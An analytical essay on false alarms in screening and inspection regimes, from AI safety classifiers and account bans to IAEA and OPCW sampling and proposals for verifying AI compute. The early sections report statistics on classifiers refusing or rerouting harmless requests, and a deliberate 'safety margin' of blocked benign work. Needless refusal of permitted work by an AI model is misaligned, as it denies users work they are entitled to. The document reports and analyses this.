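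The number of false alarms depends on traffic. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users of Anthropic's products worldwide. If each user made one request a day and 0.05% were wrongly refused, there would be 9,000 to 15,000 wrongful refusals daily. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take about 280 to 470 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Many people make dozens of requests a day, so the real number could be much higher.

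### When a developer chooses more false alarms

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also covered distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train its own. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. If the same daily users each had one session, up to 0.9 to 1.5 million sessions a day could still have included a switch, although not all of those people used Fable 5.

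This 5% can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and the new classifiers covered more subjects. They were also deliberately stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A later update to the cybersecurity classifier stopped one kind of misuse more reliably but flagged more routine programming work.

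The same trade-off appeared in biology, where the classifiers blocked almost all queries at launch. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results became much less likely to trigger the classifier, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it.

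Further training may not remove that last group of false alarms. A scientist developing a vaccine and a person who wants to build a weapon could send the same request, so the classifier would need information about the sender. Anthropic plans to give verified researchers separate access for this reason. It also uses "account trust signals" to reduce false alarms on its newer Opus models. The classifiers on those models check files and search results as well as the user's words, so a harmless user can trigger one with text that someone else wrote.

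Anthropic could accept so many false alarms because each one does little harm. The user gets an answer from a weaker model, and no employee has to investigate, so investigation capacity barely limits this first response. An inspectorate could not easily copy this, since there is no mild automatic substitute for closing a lab. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms. This means storing the conversations of many innocent users.

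### What happens to flagged accounts?

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit an account's access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity that passes certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent some flagged programming requests to an older model and offered security professionals a way to regain full access. OpenAI expected these measures to affect a small or very small portion of traffic but gave no percentage on either page.

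Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users appealed 3.6% of bans, and 3.3% of appeals succeeded, so the company reversed 0.12% of all bans.

The share of bans that were correct could be lower than 99.88%, because many people may have opened another account or switched to a competitor instead of appealing. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also lists reasons for a ban that are unrelated to weapons or hacking, such as creating an account from an unsupported country. Correct bans of this kind don't show how well the company detects dangerous projects.

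### Comparing the four systems

An alarm that nobody acted on may still have been real. An investigator may have lacked the time to read a suspicious activity report, or may need it only years later. A passenger may have changed plans before the police could meet the flight. A DNA customer who withdraws an order when asked to explain it may be annoyed or have something to hide, and the company will usually never find out which. When an AI classifier refuses a request, normally nobody investigates.

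Police sometimes arrest innocent people, and the FBI opens investigations that end without charges, so acting on an alarm doesn't prove that the threat was real. Counting only arrests or convictions as real threats usually gives a low estimate of precision, while counting every alarm that passed a first review gives a high one.

The table is not a fair basis for ranking the systems. A SAR has already passed a human review, whereas a German passenger match has not. The rows also count different things, including reports, travel records, requests and accounts, and their targets range from outstanding penalties, such as an unserved prison sentence, to weapons work. None of the rows includes threats the system missed.

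| System and period | Screened | Flagged | Confirmed or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suspicious activity reports, fiscal 2025 | Not published | 4.8 million reports | 20,132 reports named subjects of five FBI programs |
| German passenger records, 2024 | 548 million records | 214,240 matches | 89,982 passed on after review; 1,525 arrests |
| Austrian passenger records, February to May 2019 | 7.63 million records | Roughly 37,000 to 50,000 matches | 51 confirmed; 30 interventions |
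| Synthetic DNA orders | About 80% of orders | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifiers, one month | All exchanges; number not published | About 5.5% at the first stage; 0.05% refused | Not published |
| Claude Fable 5 classifiers, June 2026 | All sessions; number not published | Less than 5% of sessions | Not published |
| Anthropic account bans, July to December 2025 | Not published | 1.45 million accounts banned | About 1,700 bans reversed; correct bans not counted |

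## Can follow-up checks remove the false alarms without entering every room?

Most of the systems in the previous section check an alarm again before anyone acts on it. A second check can remove nearly all the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Suppose a system screens the million labs, ten of which hide dangerous projects, in two stages. Each stage flags 95% of the dangerous labs it checks and 1% of the harmless ones, and the second stage checks only labs the first has flagged. On average, the first stage flags 9.5 of the ten projects and about 10,000 harmless labs. If the two stages make errors independently, the second flags about nine of those projects and 100 of those harmless labs. Detection falls from 95% to about 90%, but the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.1% to 8%. A third independent stage of the same kind would leave 8.6 projects and one false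 alarm, so about 90% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Checking in two stages also saves money, because only 10,000 labs need the second check. If each of those checks took an hour, about six full-time employees could finish them in a year.

### Harmless labs that fail every check

Errors in different checks are rarely independent. A vaccine maker may buy the same equipment, order the same genes and use as much power for its freezers as a weapons project would. Its purchase records, deliveries and power readings would all look suspicious for the same innocent reason. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 first-stage false alarms come from labs that look dangerous on every remote check. The second stage removes 99% of the other 9,000 but none of these 1,000, leaving about 1,090 false alarms.

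| Illustration: remote stages completed | Projects still flagged, of 10 | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms with 1,000 look-alikes | Precision with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 100 | 1,090 | 0.82% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1 | 1,001 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.81% |

With look-alikes, the third stage achieves almost nothing, and the fourth slightly lowers precision because it clears some projects by mistake and no more harmless labs. Even if the remote checks never missed a project, precision could not rise above about 1%, because only ten of the 1,010 flagged labs would be projects.

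Misses can be correlated too, since a careful group that hides its purchases may also disguise its power use. If every stage missed the same projects, detection would stay at 95% however many stages there were, but more remote checks would never find the other 5%.

Evidence helps tell a dangerous project from a harmless look-alike only if one is more likely to produce it than the other. The two look the same from outside, so the evidence that separates them must be inside, such as the contents of a freezer or the code running on a set of chips. To get it, an agency needs a person inside who will talk, an instrument inside that it trusts, or an inspector who goes in.

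Remote stages still spare most labs a visit. If each inspection took 40 hours, the roughly 1,100 labs left after two stages would need about 27 full-time inspectors, compared with 250 to inspect every lab flagged at the first stage. Inspectors would enter about one lab in 900, and more than 99% of those labs would be innocent.

### Reports from people inside

An employee who has seen the work can report what remote checks cannot show. Some reports are false, but these tend to come from grudges and misunderstandings, which have little to do with electricity use.

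Suppose that each year 30% of hidden projects lead to a tip and one harmless lab in 1,000 is falsely reported. Across the million labs, tips alone would produce 1,000 false leads and three true ones. Among the labs still flagged after two remote stages, there would be about one false tip and 2.7 true ones, a precision of about 70%. If look-alikes attracted ten times as many false tips because their work worries people, precision would drop to about 21%, which is still far better than the remote checks alone. But about six of the projects would be in flagged labs that nobody had reported. Tips can therefore help inspectors decide which labs to visit first, but the lack of a tip is a poor reason to clear a flagged lab.

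The chance of a tip depends on how many people know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that AI developers had named for their models in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With five people, it would be 5%. Both figures are probably too high, because a violator would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible.

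Employees also need a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could use a supervised computer to check what their employer has declared about their work, so someone who knew of no violation might still notice a false statement.

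Paying whistleblowers can encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023, paying 10% to 30% of the fines their information helped bring. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only for claims that someone else can confirm.

### Entering on suspicion

Inspectors who enter a lab can open the freezer, read the notebooks and question the staff, so they can clear harmless labs that no remote check could clear. But the visit is hard to justify. After two remote stages in the illustration, only about one flagged lab in 120 has a dangerous project, and a judge might well refuse a warrant on those odds. High electricity use alone did not justify entry in Surrey, and police in Sacramento normally looked for other evidence too.

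Asking for an explanation before sending anyone often makes sense. A question is useful if honest owners can answer it more easily than violators can. If nine in ten of the 1,090 harmless labs could produce records that a violator could not fake, such as a contract that the customer confirms, the remaining 109 or so would still need a visit.

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings about AI. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then concentrate their interviews, sampling and analysts on the suspicious site. If doubts remained, they could ask to see more private material and, in extreme cases, demand that the operator turn off its chips during the investigation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, responds to some unclear findings by remeasuring a site's entire inventory. Because this is slow and expensive,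 honest operators have a reason to keep good records and avoid false alarms.

### What can AI triage add?

AI can make each investigation much cheaper. In the study of DNA customers, a check cost about a twelfth as much with AI help. An agency that could investigate 250,000 alarms a year instead of 20,000 could set a lower threshold for raising an alarm, and by the earlier calculation it would detect about 99% of projects instead of 83%.

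That calculation assumed that every investigation reaches the right answer. An AI system that rereads the same purchase records and power readings can correct careless errors, such as confusing two companies with similar names, but these errors are among the 9,000 ordinary false alarms. If a look-alike and a real project produce the same readings, no analysis of those readings can tell them apart. The AI system would need new information, such as the lab's notebooks or the code on its chips.

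An AI auditor might be allowed to see more than a human inspector because, as Baker and colleagues note, an operator can wipe its memory after it has read confidential material. In 2025 they thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Using one model for every case would also create a new kind of correlated error, because a violator who found a cover story that got past the model could use it everywhere.

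### A data center that both sides trust

Owners may refuse an inspection to protect legitimate secrets. A check that revealed only a yes or no would remove much of that objection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how this could work for AI. It calls the party that must show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. These could be two rival countries.

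1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the Prover's data center and keep monitoring it so that nobody can alter it. They also build and guard a second data center together, preferably in a neutral country.
2. While the Prover's chips train or run an AI system, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that a computer derives from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but it prevents the Prover from later passing off different data as the original. The Verifier receives only these strings.
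3. The Prover sends the data itself to the neutral center in encrypted form, and the Verifier sends its tests, which may also be secret.
4. Computers at the neutral center check the data against the earlier commitments and then run the tests.
5. Both sides learn the results, such as whether a training run stayed within an agreed limit, and the center deletes the data.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets two parties run agreed code on their data without either being able to take the other's. They could also come from new devices on the data center's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but they leave open how hard and expensive the network version would be at large scale.

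If the automated tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could examine an agreed part of the data inside the neutral center and answer each question with a single yes or no. They would remember what they saw, so one option in the proposal is to ban them from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. Another is to have them live in isolation for years, which would be unworkable in most situations, according to the report.

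Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The main technical barrier to the neutral center is security, because no publicly known method reliably protects it against the best state hackers. Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its H100-generation chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

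This design is especially useful against false alarms because its tests run on the data itself instead of on an indirect sign such as power use. A company whose chips look suspicious from outside could show what the chips had been doing. However, inspectors must still enter the building to examine the hardware, so the design protects the secrets on the chips but not the privacy of the room. It also covers only declared computers. If the owner of a flagged warehouse denies having any AI chips, there is nothing to test, and someone has to look inside.

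*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an informal working draft, describes a variant in which confidential data never leaves the Prover's site. Simple devices on the network produce the commitments, and the Verifier later picks random samples for testing in a sealed room. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The system is meant to be installable within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. It too depends on guards, cameras and physical inspections.

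### Six ways to check large AI projects

Baker and colleagues looked for methods that could each verify an agreement without the others. Three of the six they found are technical:

- **Security features in the chips.** Each chip would sign a record of its work, showing which code and data produced which model.
- **Network taps.** Devices would log a random sample of the data passing between chips, and software would compare it with the work the operator had declared.
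- **Analog sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments would show roughly how much computing the chips had done. The Verifier would rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that it was real, then see whether all the declared work added up to the measured total.

The others rely on people. They are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

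| Approach | Readiness in 2025 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Secure versions could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Some versions could be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Methods of analysis are unfinished, and encrypted traffic is unreadable without the key |
| Analog sensors | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain | Imprecise, so a small violation could go unnoticed |
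| Whistleblower programs | Ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Simple, with many precedents | Depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Already in use, and needs no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

All six methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues expect that small-scale use could fall within the sensors' margin of error and would involve too few people for whistleblowing or interviews to be reliable. Chip features and network taps might still work for small projects, but only on machines that have them.

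The sensors could produce false alarms of their own. To stop an operator from hiding work, the Verifier has to assume the chips run efficiently. If it assumes the chips achieve 50% of their theoretical maximum and an honest operator's software achieves only 40%, a fifth of the expected computing will seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help such operators become more efficient, which would benefit both sides.

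Six methods can reduce false alarms or add to them, depending on how the Verifier combines them. Suppose each detects half of all violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest operators, and their errors are independent. If the Verifier acts on any single alarm, it detects 98% of violations but flags almost 6% of honest operators. If it waits for alarms from at least two methods, it detects 89% and flags about 0.15%. Requiring two alarms is the better rule when investigations are expensive, although shared errors would again make the real results worse.

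### What would work in a biology lab?

Biology labs have no close equivalent, because no chip or meter records everything that happens at a bench. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001.

Partial equivalents exist. Chemical weapons inspectors can set their analysis equipment to report only chemicals on an agreed list, which keeps a company's other products secret. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses cryptography to compare DNA orders with a list of hazards without learning what the orders contain. A lab inspection could combine these ideas. Inspectors would swab the benches and freezers, and a sealed machine would look for agreed stretches of DNA and display only whether it found any.

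Testing samples for a dangerous pathogen could help clear a lab that had no reason to keep it. It would not clear a vaccine maker that works with the pathogen legally, because the test would be positive whatever the lab was doing with it. Harmless relatives of the pathogen could also cause a positive result, as they did in BioWatch, and a group with a few days' warning could clean the benches. Someone would still have to enter the lab to take the samples.

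A benchtop DNA synthesizer could store a cryptographic commitment for every sequence it printed, which might be the closest thing to a chip's record of its work. Inspectors could later test the full list for dangerous sequences without reading a company's designs. The records would cover the DNA a lab had printed on that machine, but not what the lab grew or altered afterwards.

### Can a violator blame a malfunction?

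Frequent false alarms give a violator an excuse. When a technical check finds a mismatch, the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that changed a bit in a chip's memory, or a mistake in the checking software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that the Verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Violators have less reason to fear detection if they expect others to accept a malfunction as the explanation. But if the Verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse.

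The problem grows with the number of checks. According to the draft, millions of computing jobs would be screened every day. With one million checks a day and one false mismatch per million, there would be 365 false alarms a year, and a real violation could easily be mistaken for a false alarm.

The draft first proposes testing the system in advance to learn how common each malfunction is, so that an operator's excuse can be compared with a known rate. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If each chip counts as one device, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have at most about 26 a year, so an operator who blamed cosmic rays for 200 mismatches in a year would not be believable. A random error also disappears when someone repeats the computation.

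The draft also calls for both sides to agree beforehand on a series of investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. Agreeing early matters because officials under pressure may prefer whichever explanation causes them less trouble. But the draft contains no such procedure, only a question to readers about what one should look like.

Its other argument is that the Verifier needs to catch a secret violator only once. This is true only if people believe the alarm. If each act of cheating has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm, someone who cheats 20 times is almost certain to trigger at least one. But if others accept the violator's excuse nine times out of ten, the chance of being caught falls to 5% per attempt, and 36% of such violators would get through all 20.

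Repeated alarms are harder to explain away than a single one. Suppose monthly checks of the million labs flag 1% of harmless labs at random and detect each project half the time. Over a year, about 114,000 harmless labs would have at least one alarm, but only about 200 would have three or more. On average, 9.8 of the ten projects would also have three or more. Counting alarms helps only against random errors, because a harmless look-alike would set off the alarm every month and its owner would truthfully give the same explanation each time.

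Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that nobody can build up a serious violation from many small ones that are each easy to excuse. Such penalties might work between two governments that can argue over each case. But among the million labs, penalties imposed after two remote stages would fall on about 120 innocent labs for every real project, and a penalty mild enough to be fair to those labs would hardly deter someone building a weapon.

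## Can random inspections replace alarms?

The methods so far all rely on some sign that one lab is more suspicious than another. Inspectors can also choose labs by lottery, much as tax offices pick some returns to audit. A lottery produces no false alarms because it doesn't use alarms, and a violator can't avoid it by disguising purchases or power use. But a lottery rarely finds a violation that takes place at only one or two sites.

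### The sampling formula

Suppose inspectors visit *n* of *N* units at random and a violation occupies *r* of them. Each of those *r* units escapes a visit with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*, and all of them escape with a chance of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. The chance that inspectors visit at least one is therefore

chance of a hit ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

| Illustration: labs the violation occupies, of one million | Chance of a hit with 10,000 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
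|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 95% | 9,900 |

The ten hidden projects in the illustration each occupy a single lab, which is the worst case for random inspections. If inspectors used all 20,000 investigations on random visits, they would find 0.2 projects a year on average, compared with about eight if they followed an alarm with a d′ of 3. Random selection is equivalent to an alarm with a d′ of zero, because it picks dangerous and harmless labs at the same rate. Even with a d′ of 1, following the alarm would uncover about 1.5 projects a year, so an agency with any useful signal should send most of its inspectors to the labs it flags.

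Random visits are still worth some of the budget because they can show how much the alarms miss. If inspectors visited 10,000 random labs and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 300 of the million were dangerous, but they could not tell whether there were ten or none.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognize every violation they see. If they missed the violation at 30% of the violating labs they visited, each independently of the others, the chance of catching a violation spread over 300 labs would fall from 95% to 88%. If instead there were a 30% chance that the violator had a disguise that fooled every inspector, the chance of catching it would fall to 67%. A lab missing from the inspectors' list would never be inspected.

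### How nuclear inspectors use sampling

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power plants and other civilian sites into weapons. Measuring every container would take too long, so inspectors often measure a random sample. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sample size as

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

This is the sampling formula solved for *n*. β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of containers someone would have to empty to get a given amount of material. That amount is often one "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium), roughly enough that nobody could rule out a bomb being made from it.

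Inspectors commonly aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of sampling at least one container that someone has tampered with. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing one kilogram of plutonium. Someone taking 8 kilograms would have to empty at least eight cans, so inspectors would need to check 28 cans for a 20% chance, 83 for a 50% chance and 251 for a 90% chance.

A country could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. A random sample of only 29 cans would then have a 90% chance of including at least one of those 80, but inspectors would need a more precise instrument to notice that a tenth of the plutonium in a can was gone. The agency therefore divides its sample among different measuring methods, and some sampling plans minimize the number of the most precise measurements. The real detection rate can fall short of the target because instruments miss some of the tampering.

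Inspectors also compare a plant's records with the material they measure. Small amounts always seem to be missing or left over because no measurement is exact. The agency chooses a false-alarm probability in advance, for example 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. Its chance of missing a real loss then depends on the plant's measurement error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a loss of 8 kilograms is four standard deviations (a d′ of 4) and would trigger an alarm about 95% of the time. In a larger plant with a standard deviation of 8 kilograms, the same loss would do so only 9% of the time.

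A false-alarm rate of 1% is manageable in nuclear inspections because there are few sites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If each activity ended in one test with that error rate, there would be about 30 false alarms a year, compared with 10,000 if a million labs were each tested once.

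The numerical targets are less authoritative than their precision might suggest. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Inspectors can find evidence only while it exists. If secret work leaves visible signs for 30 days and inspectors visit once a year on a random date, they have about an 8% chance of arriving in time. Wiping surfaces with a cloth and analyzing the collected particles improves the odds, since the particles can reveal past work.

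The largest failures involved sites outside the sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the older nuclear safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (Listner, Canty and colleagues) describes how that failure led the International Atomic Energy Agency to look beyond declared sites.

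Inspectors now rely on their own analysis and on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. The strongest version of the system has had no known major failures, according to Baker, but it has had few real tests because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

### Choosing among 4,441 chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) comes closer to inspecting ordinary businesses at random. Besides sites that handle the chemicals listed in the treaty, it inspects plants that make other carbon-based chemicals for peaceful uses. At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 4,441 such plants open to inspection in 80 countries. Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or about 3%. If every plant were equally likely to be picked each year, a plant would wait 32 years on average for a visit at that rate and have a 27%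 chance of at least one visit in ten years.

In practice, the OPCW weights its lottery toward plants that are more relevant to the treaty. According to its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), each plant gets a relevance score. In each country, the plants that inspectors have not yet visited are split into three equal pools by score, and roughly 70% of all inspections come from the top pool. In the plan for 2022, plants with high scores made up 22% of the total and received 40% of the inspections, so they had about 1.8 times the average chance of a visit. With the same weighting in 2024, their chance would have been about 5.6% for the year.

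The score works as a weak alarm, and the lottery gives low-scoring plants some chance of a visit. Otherwise, a violator who knew that inspectors never visited a certain kind of plant would use one.

The selection rules still give violators some useful information. Each country has a limit on inspections per year, so once a country reaches it, its plants face no more random inspections until January. A plant is also less likely to get a second visit soon after its first. According to OPCW figures, 34 of the 169 inspections in the 2015 plan were repeat visits. The OPCW changed the rules in 2019 to make quick repeats rarer, and the 2022 plan had only 16 repeat visits among 162 inspections.

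In 2024, the organization carried out 200 industry inspections of all kinds. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, but none led to an "uncertainty", the organization's term for an unresolved doubt. This is only weak evidence that every plant complies, partly because inspectors took samples for analysis in just six inspections. Even if the 137 ordinary plants inspected had been a simple random sample of the 4,441, and inspectors would have recognized any violation, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 95 plants were in violation.

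This lottery also covers only declared plants. It could not have picked the weapons production facility and four research and development sites that Syria left out of its declaration and added later.

An alarm based on paperwork might work even worse. The OPCW compares countries' reports of their trade in listed chemicals, and for 2023 it found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold. An alarm that responded to every discrepancy would have flagged 70% of these transfers, and most of the discrepancies were probably clerical errors.

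### Sampling AI chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to apply sampling to AI. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model in its memory. The owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips. If the owner could not show that a snapshot came from a permitted run, it would count as a violation. The scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up an unrecorded stock.

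Random inspection suits large training runs because they occupy thousands of chips. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one chip from a forbidden run, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips if the run used 10,000 chips, about 60,000 if it used 1,000, and about 3.4 million if it used only 16.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that every chip in the run holds a usable snapshot and that inspectors draw each chip separately from the world's supply. Testing 1,000 chips in each of six randomly chosen buildings would be much cheaper than testing 6,000 chips scattered across the world. But chips in one building often work on the same job, so testing 1,000 of them might reveal little more than testing one.

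Baker estimated that checking chips in data centers would cost about as much as countries already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. That rough estimate leaves out small computers and assumes that people could not use ordinary consumer chips to get around the rules. The method would also need more research to secure the chips' records and keep the chip owners' work private.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, concluded that data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training runs. Without those logs, an inspector would see the chips but not what they had computed. Inspections could still reveal a forbidden data center, such as one larger than an agreement allowed.

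Later proposals change what inspectors sample. In the informal draft described earlier, inspectors would retest random pieces of a data center's recorded work instead of checking its chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with routine visits to the largest facilities. Unusual readings would automatically trigger other inspections, so false alarms would again be a problem.

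### When does a small chance of getting caught deter?

Random inspections can prevent violations that they would be unlikely to detect. Suppose a violator gains *G* from a violation that inspectors miss and loses *L* if they catch it, and *p* is the chance that they catch it. On average, the violation is worth

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Running a dangerous project stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught, *p*, is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from going undetected and *L* is the penalty for being caught. To deter the project, the penalty must therefore be more than (1 − *p*) / *p* times the gain.

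| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

A fine might deter a company that hopes to save money by training a model without a license. If it would gain $1 million and has a 1% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $99 million, and the company would have to be able to pay it.

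Theorists call this an inspection game because the inspectors face a choice too. If everyone obeys the rules, inspections look like a waste of money, but if inspections stop, violations become attractive. Suppose a visit costs $10,000 and an undetected project would cause $10 billion of harm. An agency that weighed each visit's cost against its expected benefit would stop visiting once fewer than one lab in a million was dangerous. Neither side can settle on always or never acting, and in equilibrium the violation rate is one in a million, which still leaves one dangerous project among the million labs.

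In this version of the game, a higher penalty doesn't reduce violations, because the violation rate depends on the cost of a visit and the harm it could prevent. A higher penalty only allows the agency to make fewer visits.

An agency can do better by committing to a number of inspections in advance and carrying them out even if it expects to find nothing. If the chance of getting caught is high enough, violations never become worthwhile. The OPCW (2025) does something like this. Its member states approve a number of industry inspections with the budget, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Such commitments can still fail. Inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

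Deterrence depends on how a violator sees the odds of being caught and the penalty, so it can fail even when both are high enough by calculation. A cult member who expects to die in an attack may not care about prison. Someone who believes a weapon will save their country may value success so highly that no penalty would deter them. For a government, the penalty depends on whether other governments are willing to impose one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. If a lottery picks the sites, no one has to make an accusation, but someone still has to act on what inspectors find.

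Random inspections are also less likely to catch short projects. If inspectors visit 1% of labs a year, a project that takes three months and leaves no trace has only about a 0.25% chance of being caught. The penalty would then have to be about 400 times the gain to deter violators.

Weak inspections can even encourage violations between rival countries. Baker notes that a country may break an agreement because it expects others to do so first. In the simple game above, a player loses nothing by obeying the rules, but a country that obeys while its rival secretly builds a weapon could lose a great deal.

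### What does a lottery cost the innocent?

Nearly all random inspections would disrupt innocent people's work, because nearly all labs are innocent. In the illustration, 10,000 random visits a year would find one of the ten projects about once a decade. That is 100,000 visits for each project found, compared with about 2,400 investigations when inspectors follow an alarm with a d′ of 3. At 40 hours per visit, the program would need 250 full-time inspectors. If each visit also occupied two lab employees for the whole 40 hours, it would take 800,000 hours of staff time a year. This averages less than an hour per lab, but it would all fall on the 1% of labs visited that year, which would lose 80 hours each.

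Visits can also expose trade secrets. Inspectors at a chemical plant generally ask for business registration papers, production records such as batch logs, and a complete list of the chemicals on site, according to OPCW guidance. Many visits also lead to more paperwork. In 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 industry inspections.

Random inspections also burden plants that inspectors never visit. Choosing plants at random requires a list, so countries have to collect information on thousands of chemical plants and keep it up to date. A list of every biology lab would be far longer, and a thief or a hostile government might find it useful.

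A random visit carries less stigma than one that follows an alarm, because it doesn't suggest that anyone suspects the lab. A fair draw also can't single out an ethnic group, as the plaintiffs in the Sacramento lawsuit say the electricity searches did. But a random draw gives inspectors no evidence against a particular lab, so they might struggle to get a warrant. Governments could make random visits a condition of a laboratory license, but someone running a secret lab in a garage wouldn't apply for a license.

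## What happens when the thing to find fits in one room or one machine?

Random inspections work well against a violation spread across hundreds of sites but rarely catch one that fits in a single room. Alarms also become less useful as projects shrink. There are more rooms than buildings and more machines than rooms, so inspectors can investigate a smaller share of the possible locations. A smaller project tends to use less power, buy less equipment and employ fewer people, so it looks more like the harmless projects around it.

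Suppose inspectors can again handle 20,000 investigations a year. Among one million labs with a d′ of 3, they would detect about 83% of hidden projects. Now suppose each lab has 100 rooms, any of which could hold a project, and that the d′ for a single room is only 2. Inspectors could investigate one room in 5,000 and would detect Φ(2 − 3.54), or about 6%, of hidden projects. The larger number of units alone would lower detection to 29%, and the weaker signal alone to 48%. With ten hidden projects, inspectors would find fewer than one a year instead of about eight, and each find would take about 32,000 investigations instead of 2,400.

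Hiring more inspectors would not solve this. To get back to 83%, the agency would have to investigate about 14.6 million rooms a year. At 40 hours per room, that would take 365,000 full-time inspectors. To reach the same rate with the original staff, the d′ for a single room would have to be about 4.5.

Monitoring whole buildings instead of rooms would not help either, because the other rooms add their own variation. If a building has 100 rooms that vary independently, its total varies ten times as much as the reading for one room. A project with a d′ of 2 in its room then has a d′ of only 0.2 in the building's total. Inspectors who used these totals to choose among a million buildings would visit about 3% of the buildings with a project, compared with 2% if they chose at random.

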